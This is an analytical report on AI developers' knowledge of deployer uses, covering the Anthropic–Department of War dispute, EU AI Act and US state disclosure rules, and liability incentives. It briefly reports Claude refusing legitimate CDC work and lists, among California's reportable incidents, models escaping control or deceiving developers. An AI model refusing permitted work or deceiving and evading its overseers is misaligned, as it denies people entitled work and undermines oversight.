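Suppose an analyst at a contractor gives Claude a list of phone calls and asks it to work out who belongs to the same circle. The bans would allow this for a foreign spy ring but not as part of a program that covers millions of Americans. The list alone might not show which case it is, and Anthropic would never see it. Anthropic would have to rely on the analyst's employer and the Department to apply the ban to themselves, and would probably hear of a breach only from a contractor, a leak or a journalist.

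Training can partly replace a promise, because a model trained to refuse a task will refuse it even on a network its developer cannot see. The appeal court relied on this when it held that Anthropic manipulates Claude. But the model has only the text it is given. It can refuse an explicit request to spy on a named American, but it cannot detect that a harmless-looking list is one of thousands. It can also refuse legitimate work, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025.

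The Department spent months trying to remove these two bans from the contract, although Anthropic could not have detected a breach. If the words had no force, the Department could have signed the contract and ignored them. Its lawyers and contractors may take a written ban seriously even if nobody checks compliance, in which case the promise had some value to Anthropic. Or Hegseth may have objected to any supplier limiting what the military can lawfully do. In January he had ordered the "any lawful use" term into every Department contract for AI, which suggests that he cared about the principle. Both motives may have played a part, and the court records do not show how much each mattered.

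The Department also had to trust that Anthropic had put nothing unwanted in each new version of Claude, because it could not inspect the model's internals to confirm this. During the appeal hearing, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the Department could test each version on its own tasks before using it, while Anthropic had no similar way to check the Department's conduct.

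### What the question cost

Anthropic estimated that the government's full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100 percent and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm. One partner, whose contract was worth millions of dollars a year, moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model.

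Most of this did not happen. Judge Lin suspended the measures in March, before her final ruling. The D.C. Circuit left the second label in effect while it considered the case and described the harm as a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That label applies only to work for the Department. The court also noted reports that Anthropic's valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

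Only a small part of any loss can be attributed to the executive's comment. The dispute over terms was months old by then, and neither court treated the comment as the main cause. Michael's memo lists it last, as something that made a hostile posture worse. Still, the comment became part of the case against Anthropic and remained so after Amodei said the company had no objection.

The government's lawyers also listed the disease-control agency's trouble with Claude among the reasons the Department had lost trust in Anthropic, though Judge Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with how the company had resolved it. After this, a cautious lawyer might well advise a developer's staff never to ask a contractor casually about a particular operation.

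The exclusion also made contractors trace their use of Claude. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says that contractors whose agreements contain certain standard clauses may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products for government work, even indirectly, and report it. The National Law Review reports that many contractors have received requests to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products at all, and it points to hard cases such as an accounting tool with Claude built in. This is more than Anthropic has ever required its ordinary customers to tell it. But the information goes to the government, which wants it so that it can remove the model, and contractors have no obligation to share it with Anthropic.

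### The customer's case

A customer can reasonably see a supplier's questions as a sign of trouble. Writing for a think tank that supported the Department, Thayer argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when the supplier of an essential AI system reserves control over lawful uses. On this view, a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but the Department must be able to count on the tools it has bought. Katsas similarly wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude so that it would not perform functions the Department considered necessary (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

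Even a customer acting in good faith can have reason not to disclose a high-stakes use. A developer that learns of the use can help, but it can also refuse the sale or restrict the model, and the customer has no guarantee that it won't. A military planner who has built an operation around a model, or a hospital that has rebuilt its discharge process around one, has much more to lose from a refusal than to gain from extra support. Either can continue using the model by not disclosing the use. An official with classified plans may also be legally barred from telling the developer about them.

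Anthropic had answers to the sabotage part of the Department's concerns. It could not switch off an installed model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. A company planning to sabotage a customer would also have little reason to announce its doubts months in advance. Judge Lin said the Department had not explained its leap from open disagreement to sabotage, and her reasoning on this point seems sound.

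A customer may still worry about future supply, because a developer that dislikes what it learns about the customer's use may decline to renew the contract or train the next version to refuse more. The customer can protect itself with ordinary contract terms, such as a long notice period or the right to keep running an installed version, or it can buy elsewhere. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the Department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and objects only to the national security label.

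Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. He was negotiating, so this may have been partly a bluff. But if large customers do prefer suppliers that don't ask about uses, asking puts a developer at a disadvantage against its competitors, and a customer with enough bargaining power can require a developer not to ask as a condition of the sale.

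### How far one customer supports general conclusions

Few customers resemble the Department, which has state secrets to protect and can invoke national security laws against a supplier, with a president publicly on its side. A hospital that objects to a developer's questions can normally do no more than cancel its subscription. The dispute was also political, and a different administration might have ignored the same comment.

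The main dispute was also about permission. The Department openly wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and it was willing to lose Anthropic as a supplier rather than go without that right in writing. Only the exchange about the January operation involved a developer trying to learn about a use after the fact, and the fullest account of it comes from an official who was arguing for Anthropic's exclusion. One episode cannot show how often customers resent a developer's questions or how severely they respond.

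The findings about what Anthropic could see apply beyond the Pentagon, because they depend on where the model runs. A developer would see just as little if a bank installed its model on an isolated network that sent no logs back. The contractor's position is also common. A company that sells the Department software containing Claude has to keep the Department happy, just as an integrator that sells discharge software to hospitals has to keep the hospitals happy. If Anthropic asked the integrator which wards rely on the software, the integrator would have reason to say little, or to warn the hospital that Anthropic was asking.

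Other companies that sell to the American government have the most direct reason for concern. The National Law Review argues that, on the appeal court's reading, a software company could count as a supply chain risk because it can push updates, or because it can cut off a customer that does not pay. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the same could happen to a logistics firm that will not send its staff into a war zone without adequate protection. Until courts answer these questions, a supplier with doubts about how the Department uses its product takes a legal risk by building a limit into it, and Michael's memo gives it a reason not to ask questions either.

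## What does the law require deployers to tell developers?

No American statute required anyone to answer when Anthropic's executive asked about the military operation of January 2026. Most deployers are equally free to keep quiet. Most disclosure duties in the AI laws of the EU and several American states require information to pass from the company that makes a model to the companies that build on it, and then to deployers and the people their decisions affect. Others require disclosure to regulators. Among these laws, only the EU's AI Act requires deployers to inform the companies that supply them. That duty covers only uses the Act classes as high-risk, concerns dangers and accidents rather than the use itself, and does not apply until December 2027.

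### The timetable after the 2026 changes

The AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

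The EU did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates*. So in December 2026, a developer must already inform the companies that build on its model, but those companies and their customers have no obligations to the developer under the Act.

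Some deployers may never come under the high-risk rules. A high-risk system that is already on the market or in use when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An employer that wants to rank applicants with AI therefore has a reason to start before the rules apply and change the system little afterwards. That may be difficult if the developer keeps replacing the underlying model, but it is unclear whether a new version of the model counts as a significant change. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on modified systems and on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE.

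### What a system is for

The Act classifies a system by its "intended purpose", the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documents. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that the provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of both.

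Suppose an integrator sells software for ranking job applicants, and an employer uses it to choose which staff to dismiss. The intended purpose is still recruitment, but the integrator should probably have foreseen the other use and assessed its risks. It can do that by thinking about how employers behave. The definition does not require the integrator to ask customers how they use the software, or require customers to tell it.

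General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising promotes them. The guidelines would not be binding even in final form, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But they could affect many developers. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that developers often advertise their products for recruitment and legal research, and may not be able to disclaim these uses in their terms.

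The legal category also leaves out some very high-stakes uses. The annex covers some health care decisions, such as who gets emergency treatment first, but not drafting instructions for a blood thinner. The hospital from the earlier example would fall under the high-risk rules only if its software counted as a medical device that needs outside approval. A hospital that uses an ordinary chatbot to put a doctor's prescription into plain English may not have to report to anyone under the Act.

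### What developers must pass down

Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it documentation of what the model can and cannot do. The documentation must include the model's intended tasks and its acceptable use policy. The developer can give every company the same document, so it can comply without knowing who reads it.

Under Article 25, a company that turns someone else's AI system to a high-risk purpose becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties. Since the 2026 amendments, the original provider must supply that company with technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failures, and give it access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A company that ignores such an exclusion has good reason to stay silent,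 because it cannot demand help and asking would reveal what it has done.

Developers could learn more from another part of Article 25. A company that provides a high-risk system must sign a written agreement with the supplier of any model inside it, setting out the information, technical access and other help that the supplier will give. The 2026 amendments added breaches of this rule to those that can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. A developer that negotiates such an agreement will learn that its customer is making something high-risk, and probably what it is. But the article does not require the customer to describe its product, so a developer could put the same promises into its standard terms for every customer without learning which ones are making high-risk systems.

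The rule also covers developers that publish their models' weights, because its exemption for open-source components does not apply to general-purpose models. But the Act contains no procedure for a developer to sign an agreement with a company that has downloaded the model without identifying itself.

### What deployers must report back

Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to monitor it. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used according to the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. After a "serious incident", it must immediately inform the provider, then the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination. A deployer that fails to report faces the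 same maximum fine as a company that breaches Article 25.

In draft guidance, the Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer must take over the provider's reporting duties, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the national authority no later than 15 days after the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of it, and sooner if someone has died (Springlex, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*). Because the 15 days can start before the provider knows about the incident, a careful provider will want a contract term that makes its customers report quickly. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, confirms in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*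 that incident reporting starts on the same postponed dates as the other high-risk rules.

Article 72 comes closest to requiring providers to keep learning about ordinary use. The provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, including data from deployers. The Commission was going to prescribe a binding template for this monitoring, but under the 2026 amendments it must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. If the template covers how many people a system affects and who checks its results, providers that use it will learn a good deal about the stakes.

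In all three articles, however, the provider is the company responsible for the finished system. If an integrator built that system on another company's model, the deployer's reports go to the integrator, and these articles don't require the integrator to pass them on to the model's developer.

Developers of the most powerful models have a separate duty under Article 55 to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. Freshfields notes that the draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover this duty. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Developers who follow it are expected to gather incident reports and user feedback, but the four risks they must all assess are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. Dosing errors by a model in one hospital fit none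 of these categories, so a developer could follow the code carefully without ever looking for such a case.

### A bank's hiring tool

Suppose a European bank uses a developer's model, through its programming interface, to build a tool for choosing job applicants. Punzi and colleagues describe such a tool, which extracts facts from each CV, converts them into numbers that it can compare with the job description, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist. Although the human resources department makes the final decision, the tool is still high-risk because the annex covers software that filters applications and evaluates candidates.

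In December 2026 the bank can start using the tool without telling the developer anything about it. The Act's only requirement between them is that the developer make its documentation available to the bank.

If the bank instead launches the tool after December 2, 2027, it must first document and check the tool, register it in a public EU database and sign the written agreement with the developer. The database entry must describe the tool's purpose but doesn't have to name the model inside. The bank must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them.

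Suppose the bank discovers in March 2028 that the tool has been marking down women who took time off after having a child. This is a serious incident because it breaches discrimination law. Banks and other companies that already report incidents under their own sector's rules get a simplified procedure, but it still covers breaches of fundamental rights, according to Taylor Wessing. The bank must therefore report to the national authority within 15 days. Article 26 also requires a deployer to inform the provider, but the bank is both because it built the tool, so it can satisfy this duty internally.

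The developer may still hear about the problem. The bank might suspect the model and ask for help under the written agreement. Or the national authority might be unable to finish its investigation without information about the model, and it can then ask the AI Office to get that information from the developer. But neither needs to happen if the bank fixes the tool by changing its own scoring formula.

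The bank's recruiters might instead have no special tool and paste CVs into the developer's own chatbot, asking for a ranking. If the developer has clearly excluded hiring, the bank has changed the chatbot's purpose and becomes the provider itself under Article 25, so it again has to inform only the authorities. If the developer has not excluded hiring, then under the Commission's draft interpretation the chatbot is already a high-risk system and the developer is its provider. The bank is then an ordinary deployer and has to tell the developer about the discrimination within about a day.

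| How the bank ranks applicants | Who is the provider | Whom the bank must tell after a serious incident | Does the model's developer hear of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a tool it built on the model | The bank | The national authority | Only if the bank or an authority needs its help |
| With a tool it bought from an integrator | The integrator | The integrator, then the authority | Only if the integrator or an authority needs its help |
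| With a chatbot whose developer excludes hiring | The bank | The national authority | Only if an authority needs its help |
| With a chatbot whose developer does not exclude hiring | The developer | The developer, then the authority | Yes, within about a day |

A developer that prohibits the use of its model for hiring avoids the duties of a high-risk provider, but it also gives up the reports that deployers would have to send it. Many developers will probably accept that, since the duties are expensive every year and developers rarely want to receive reports of serious incidents. Customers can still use the model for prohibited purposes, so the developer may know least about the uses it considers too risky to allow.

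### American state laws

The United States has no general federal law requiring companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour before it causes harm, according to a Reuters explainer that CNA published in September 2026. Several states have passed their own laws.

Colorado's first AI law, from 2024, covered "high-risk" systems, as the EU's does. It required developers to publish an inventory of use cases and to tell deployers about foreseeable uses and known harmful ones. A developer that discovered a risk of discrimination had 90 days to tell deployers and the state's attorney general, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Many companies considered the law unworkable. Its replacement, SB 26-189, passed the state senate 34 to 1 and the house 57 to 6, according to Nixon Peabody's *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026).

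Colorado's governor signed the new law on May 14, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law applies to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job. Developers must tell their customers about the tools' intended uses and limitations. The disclosures required of deployers go to the people they make decisions about.

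If the bank rejects an applicant in Denver, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role in it in plain language. The applicant can then ask for more, including the tool's name, version number and developer, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The developer has no right to learn that the bank used the tool to reject anyone. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

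California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate the companies that develop the most advanced models. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. They must also report the worst safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028.

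None of the three laws requires a customer to tell a developer what it uses a model for, or requires the developer to ask. In California, a developer releasing a new model must publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, and must give the public a way to contact it. A hospital could use that contact to describe its instruction sheets, but it has no duty to. California requires regular information only about developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use.

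The hospital would also be unlikely to appear in the incident reports. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Reportable incidents are harm from such a risk, theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, and a model escaping control or deceiving its developer in dangerous ways. A mistaken dose that kills one patient is normally none of these. Even if the same mistake killed 60 patients in 60 hospitals, the law probably would not treat the deaths as one incident.

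### Gaps in both directions

Researchers who study hiring tools have worried mostly that information doesn't get from model developers to the companies that build and use the tools. Punzi and colleagues turned the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into a checklist of questions for companies that build hiring tools. They concluded that a company that builds on someone else's closed model may be unable to get the technical facts it needs to show that its tool is lawful. Human resources staff then struggle to supervise the tool, and applicants bear the consequences.

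Gardhouse and colleagues also see a gap in the other direction. Some risks appear only when a customer connects a model to particular tools and uses it in a particular setting, so someone has to keep managing risks after the model is in use. They think the amended Article 25 only partly solves this, because it requires the original provider to help the new one but has the exemption for excluded uses.

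The two gaps are connected because a developer that does not know the bank is scoring Italian CVs has no reason to test the model on them, so its documentation will not contain the error rate the bank needs.

A vendor that deals directly with the deployer can have the same difficulty. In *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) assessed a tool that a large public organisation used in recruitment. They worked with an outside auditor to map what information each person or program received, what each decided and where the result went next. They examined the vendor's software and the organisation's hiring process together, so they could compare how the vendor meant the tool to work with how recruiters used it. They argue that splitting responsibility between provider and deployer creates "black boxes", because neither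 party's paperwork covers the whole decision. The paper evaluates the mapping method rather than the organisation's hiring, so it explains well how such gaps arise but gives little idea of how common they are.

### Telling regulators instead of developers

One defence of the present rules is that trade secrets are safer with a regulator than with a developer. The bank's scoring formula shows what it values in an employee, which its competitors would like to know. Some developers also sell products that compete with their customers' own, and large companies such as Palantir and Nvidia already limit their use of Claude because they worry about their data. The AI Act requires authorities to keep business information confidential, while a developer is bound only by its contract.

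Regulators are also better placed than developers to get accurate information. They can inspect a company's premises and records, and a company that gives them false or misleading information risks a fine. A developer has no such powers. If a bank describes its hiring tool inaccurately, the developer can at most sue or close the account. A regulator can also compare reports about several developers' models, which no single developer can do.

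But a regulator cannot retrain the model, so if the model is at fault, other customers remain exposed until the developer hears about it. National authorities must pass every report of a serious incident to the Commission, according to Freshfields, and the Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models, so the information could eventually reach the right company. But no rule requires anyone to tell the developer or sets a deadline for doing so. The reports also describe harm that has already happened, whereas a developer that wants to test a model before a hospital relies on it needs to know about the planned use.

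Trade secrets also don't explain why the duty stops at the provider. The Act already makes deployers report incidents to the provider of a high-risk system, a private company that may well also serve the deployer's rivals. Under Article 25, as summarised in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the provider and its suppliers must protect confidential information in their dealings with each other. Lawmakers could have extended the same arrangement to the developer of the model. They exempted law enforcement agencies from sharing sensitive operational data with providers, which suggests that they were willing to make exceptions for secrecy where they thought it necessary.

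A report to the developer would not need to contain many secrets. The bank could say that it uses the model to score about 20,000 job applicants a year and that a recruiter reads every rejected application, without revealing its formula or any applicant's name. That would be enough for the developer to decide whether to test the model for hiring bias. The bank may still have reasons to say nothing that confidentiality rules do not remove, such as fear that the developer will raise the price or refuse the sale.

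## Does liability make a developer want to know?

A developer that learns a hospital is printing its model's answers as dosing instructions can test the model on blood thinners before a patient takes the wrong dose. If the developer would be liable for the patient's injury, the test may save it money, so liability gives it a reason to find out about such uses. But knowing about them can also make it liable. Courts in negligence cases ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and a developer that has a description of the hospital's use on file can hardly claim that it could not. Its lawyers may therefore prefer that it not ask customers how they use the model.

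### One hospital under three rules

In the earlier example, the developer with 100 customers could run a $50,000 test that would halve the hospital's expected loss of $200,000 a year. The 99 advertising firms are not worth testing for, so their losses don't affect the choice. Suppose that asking all 100 customers what they use the model for costs the developer $10,000 a year, that they answer truthfully, and that a liable developer pays the whole loss.

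Under strict liability, the developer pays whether or not it knew about the use. If it doesn't ask, it expects to pay $200,000. If it asks and tests, it spends $60,000 and expects to pay $100,000 for the errors that still happen, for a total of $160,000, which saves it $40,000. Society saves the same amount, because the developer bears every cost.

Now suppose the developer is negligent only if it actually knew about the use and then failed to take reasonable care. A developer that asks about the use must spend $60,000 on the test to escape liability. It can save that $60,000 each year by not asking, but the hospital and its patients then suffer $100,000 of harm that the test would have prevented.

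Under negligence with constructive knowledge, the law treats the developer as knowing whatever it should have found out. A reasonable developer would have asked, because $60,000 spent on asking and testing prevents $100,000 of harm. A developer that didn't ask is therefore negligent and expects to pay $200,000, so it does better to ask and test.

That result assumes that every injured patient with a good claim wins. In practice a patient has to notice the error, trace it to the model and persuade a court that the developer should have asked. If only a quarter succeed, not asking costs the developer $50,000, which is less than asking and testing. Not asking is also cheaper under strict liability, at $50,000 against $85,000.

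| Rule | Developer's cost if it does not ask | Developer's cost if it asks and tests | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $200,000 | $160,000 | Asking |
| Negligence, actual knowledge | $0 | $60,000 | Not asking |
| Negligence, constructive knowledge, every good claim succeeds | $200,000 | $60,000 | Asking |
| Negligence, constructive knowledge, a quarter of good claims succeed | $50,000 | $60,000 | Not asking |

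Causation is particularly hard to prove. American civil courts normally require the patient to show that the missing test more likely than not caused the injury. A test that halves the chance of harm would have prevented only half of such injuries, so the patient falls just short. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues, in reply to a similar argument by the law professor Gabriel Weil, that courts often relax this requirement. In one well-known case, a federal appeals court accepted a finding of causation because the defendant's negligence had raised the chance of exactly the kind of accident that happened. It is less clear that a court would do this when the developer never asked the hospital about its use of the model. The patient would have to argue that the hospital would have answered, that the developer would then have tested, and that the test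 would have found the fault.

### What the law counts as knowing

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American case law that many courts follow, distinguishes "reason to know" from "should know". A person has "reason to know" a fact if the information they already hold would lead a reasonable person to infer it. A person "should know" a fact if a reasonable person in their position would have found it out, which can require an investigation. Only the "should know" standard lets a court blame a developer for not asking. The Restatement's rule on suppliers of products that are dangerous for their intended use uses "reason to know", so under that rule a developer that collects less information takes on fewer duties.

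Courts treat deliberate ignorance more severely than carelessness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a manufacturer had copied a rival's deep fryer and asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, but did not tell him about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that a defendant who believes a fact is probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it is willfully blind, and that this counts as knowledge. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), a paper on what companies know through their computer systems, similarly distinguishes deliberately avoiding a revealing source from carelessly relying on a poor one.

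A developer that deleted a question from its sign-up form because the answers alarmed its lawyers would be close to willful blindness, whereas one that never thought to ask would not be, though a court might still find it negligent. Most decisions fall between these cases, and a developer can nearly always give an innocent reason for a short form, such as not wanting to put customers off.

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) examines how American law would treat harmful text from AI models, including defamation and advice that leads to a death, and finds many obstacles to holding anyone liable. One is that some claims require proof of the defendant's state of mind. A politician who sues for defamation must show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the possibility. If a developer asks its model about a hundred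 politicians, finds that it invents crimes for six of them and releases it anyway, it has produced evidence against itself. A developer that skipped the test has no such record, so this standard can favor developers that don't test.

Henderson and colleagues argue against both broad immunity and broad liability for developers. They want the law to encourage investment in particular safeguards. Courts would then have to look at how a developer built and tested its model, and so at what it chose to find out.

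### The economics of finding out

Economists mostly study companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their own products are. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises two 1992 papers by Steven Shavell and Louis Kaplow, in which a company can learn how much harm it might cause before it decides how careful to be. Under strict liability, the company buys this information exactly when it is worth the cost to society. Under negligence, the result depends on the details of the rule, including whether courts examine the company's decision to get the information or only the care it took.

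Bajtelsmit and Thistle then add insurance. They assume that information is free, that companies dislike risk and that insurers charge a fair price. An uninformed company can buy a policy priced for the average activity. If it investigates, it may discover that its activity is more dangerous than average, and its premium will rise to match. The knowledge also helps it choose the right precautions, but the risk of a higher premium can outweigh that benefit. The company may then prefer not to know, even under strict liability. A developer with a flat-rate policy could likewise prefer not to find out that a hospital is among its customers.

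The effect on sales can also make it profitable for a firm not to learn its product's risks. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that each sell one product and don't know its expected harm. Each firm can pay to learn the harm, at a cost that varies between firms, and can then prove it to consumers, for instance by publishing test results. Consumers know only how harm is distributed across all products, and they can't tell whether a silent firm is ignorant or hiding something.

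Suppose the expected harm is equally likely to be $10 or $90 a unit, and half the firms find out which. Firms that learn their figure is $10 announce it, and those that learn it is $90 keep quiet. Two-thirds of the silent firms are then ignorant, with an average harm of $50, and one-third know their figure is $90. Consumers who work this out will assume about $63 for any silent firm. If the law instead makes firms publish whatever they learn, consumers will assume $50 for a silent firm and $90 for one with bad news. Firms then have less reason to find out, because they can no longer hide a bad result and consumers assume less harm from those that remain ignorant.

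Polinsky and Shavell prove that firms always value information more when disclosure is voluntary. Either voluntary or mandatory disclosure may be better for society, because a mandate informs consumers of unfavorable findings but leads fewer firms to look for risks. The same results hold under negligence. Under strict liability, consumers expect full compensation and don't care about the risk, so the two systems have the same effect. Firms still want information to learn what their liability will cost, and their prices then reflect the danger.

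The model leaves out the danger that worries a developer's lawyers, that learning about a harm could make the developer negligent. Its firms choose their level of care before they learn anything, and the court sets the standard at the best level of care for a product of average harm, so every firm meets the standard whatever it later discovers. The model therefore understates the appeal of ignorance for a developer that would have to act on what it learned.

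Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers, but that buyers may need the freedom to keep silent, or they will not bother to acquire useful information. An oil company would have little reason to survey land if it had to tell the owner what it found. This argument gives only weak support for a hospital's silence, because the hospital knows how it uses the model without investigating. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, however, finds that mandatory disclosure by sellers does not give the best possible result if they already know more than buyers before they investigate, as they often do. A developer is in that position, since it knows its model's weaknesses better than any customer.

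### Foreseeable harm from an AI model

Developers could argue that nobody could have foreseen a particular failure of a model. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines an AI agent that schedules a hospital's operations and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The family's lawyers would say that a scheduling error in a hospital can obviously kill. The developer's lawyers would describe the exact chain of events inside the software and call it unprecedented. Abungu thinks courts should reject the developer's narrow description when deciding whether it owed a duty of care, because developers chose designs that perform well but that nobody can fully explain, and they should not benefit from the resulting unpredictability. Courts would still examine the detailed facts when deciding whether the developer was careless. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability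 for AI Agents*, also thinks existing tort law can cope with AI after modest adjustments.

In lawsuits so far, developers don't seem to have argued much that harm was unforeseeable. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer defended dangerous behaviour by a model by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. Instead, developers have said that they took reasonable precautions. In its answer to a 2025 lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI described the safety tests it ran before releasing the model. A developer needs test records to make this defence, so in these cases knowledge helps it.

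But a developer's records can also prove that it knew of a danger, and juries may then award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss and punish the defendant. For this reason, Ramakrishnan considers strict liability, under which a developer must pay regardless of fault, only a partial cure for ignorance. Evidence that the developer knew can still greatly increase the damages. Strict liability also makes it riskier for a developer to discover that its product causes harm, because a victim then has to prove little more than causation.

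*When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2024) describes companies that delayed or reduced their liability by controlling research into the harm they caused. *The Knowledge Remedy* adds that individuals who suspect a chemical has made them ill usually cannot afford the studies they would need. An AI developer can similarly make evidence scarce by keeping less of it. In Ramakrishnan's example of a cyberattack, logs may prove that the attacker used a model through the developer's interface, but victims may never be able to prove that the attacker used a model whose weights anyone could download. A developer could therefore reduce its liability by releasing the weights, which is riskier, although a court that required reasonable care might hold that choice against it.

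Developers also have trouble claiming that they did not expect high-stakes uses. Anthropic's usage policy names medical treatment, credit and hiring as areas that need special care, and a court could treat the list as proof that Anthropic expected customers to use its models in those areas. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer cannot claim ignorance of risks identified in its own system's logs. A group labelled "explaining prescriptions to patients" in a usage study might count as identifying such a risk.

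Still, a developer can foresee that some hospital will use its model even if it doesn't know which one. Abungu's proposal would stop the developer from escaping liability at the first stage, but a court would then ask what a careful developer should have done. The developer could answer that it trained the model to be cautious about doses and required customers to have a professional check them. If the court accepts that answer, liability gives the developer no reason to ask customers how they use the model, unless courts treat asking as part of reasonable care.

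It is hard to tell how much legal fears explain why developers ask so little. OpenAI gave no reason when it stopped reviewing applications in 2022, and convenience would be enough to explain that decision. Anthropic probably would not have introduced its 30-day retention rule if it were intent on avoiding evidence. But it introduced the rule to catch attackers, and it has not shown the same determination to learn about lawful uses.

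### Should the developer or the deployer pay?

Lawmakers could hold the deployer liable instead of the developer. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, compare these two options in a mathematical model. A professional, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe action and a risky one that brings a benefit but sometimes harms other people by more than the benefit is worth. An AI system recommends one of the two. Its recommendation is right whenever its information is reliable, and right half the time by luck when its information is unreliable. A system with reliable information 90 percent of the time therefore gives the right advice 95 percent of the time.

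The professional can pay to check the AI's information and will catch some of the errors. The developer can pay to make the system more reliable, but the professional cannot see how much the developer has spent. A harmful outcome also damages the professional's reputation, whoever is liable.

If the professional is liable, they have the right incentives to check the system and to choose between the safe and the risky course, but the developer has no reason to invest in accuracy. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the professional may check less because someone else will pay. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the professional liable is better only where human checking is essential. As the technology improves, checking matters less and the case for developer liability grows stronger.

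Surprisingly, a better basic technology can make matters worse if it leads professionals to stop checking while checking is still worthwhile, and better human checkers can make the system less accurate. De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule under which the developer pays unless the professional failed to check. That rule leaves even fewer cases in which the professional should be solely liable, but courts would need proof of whether the professional checked.

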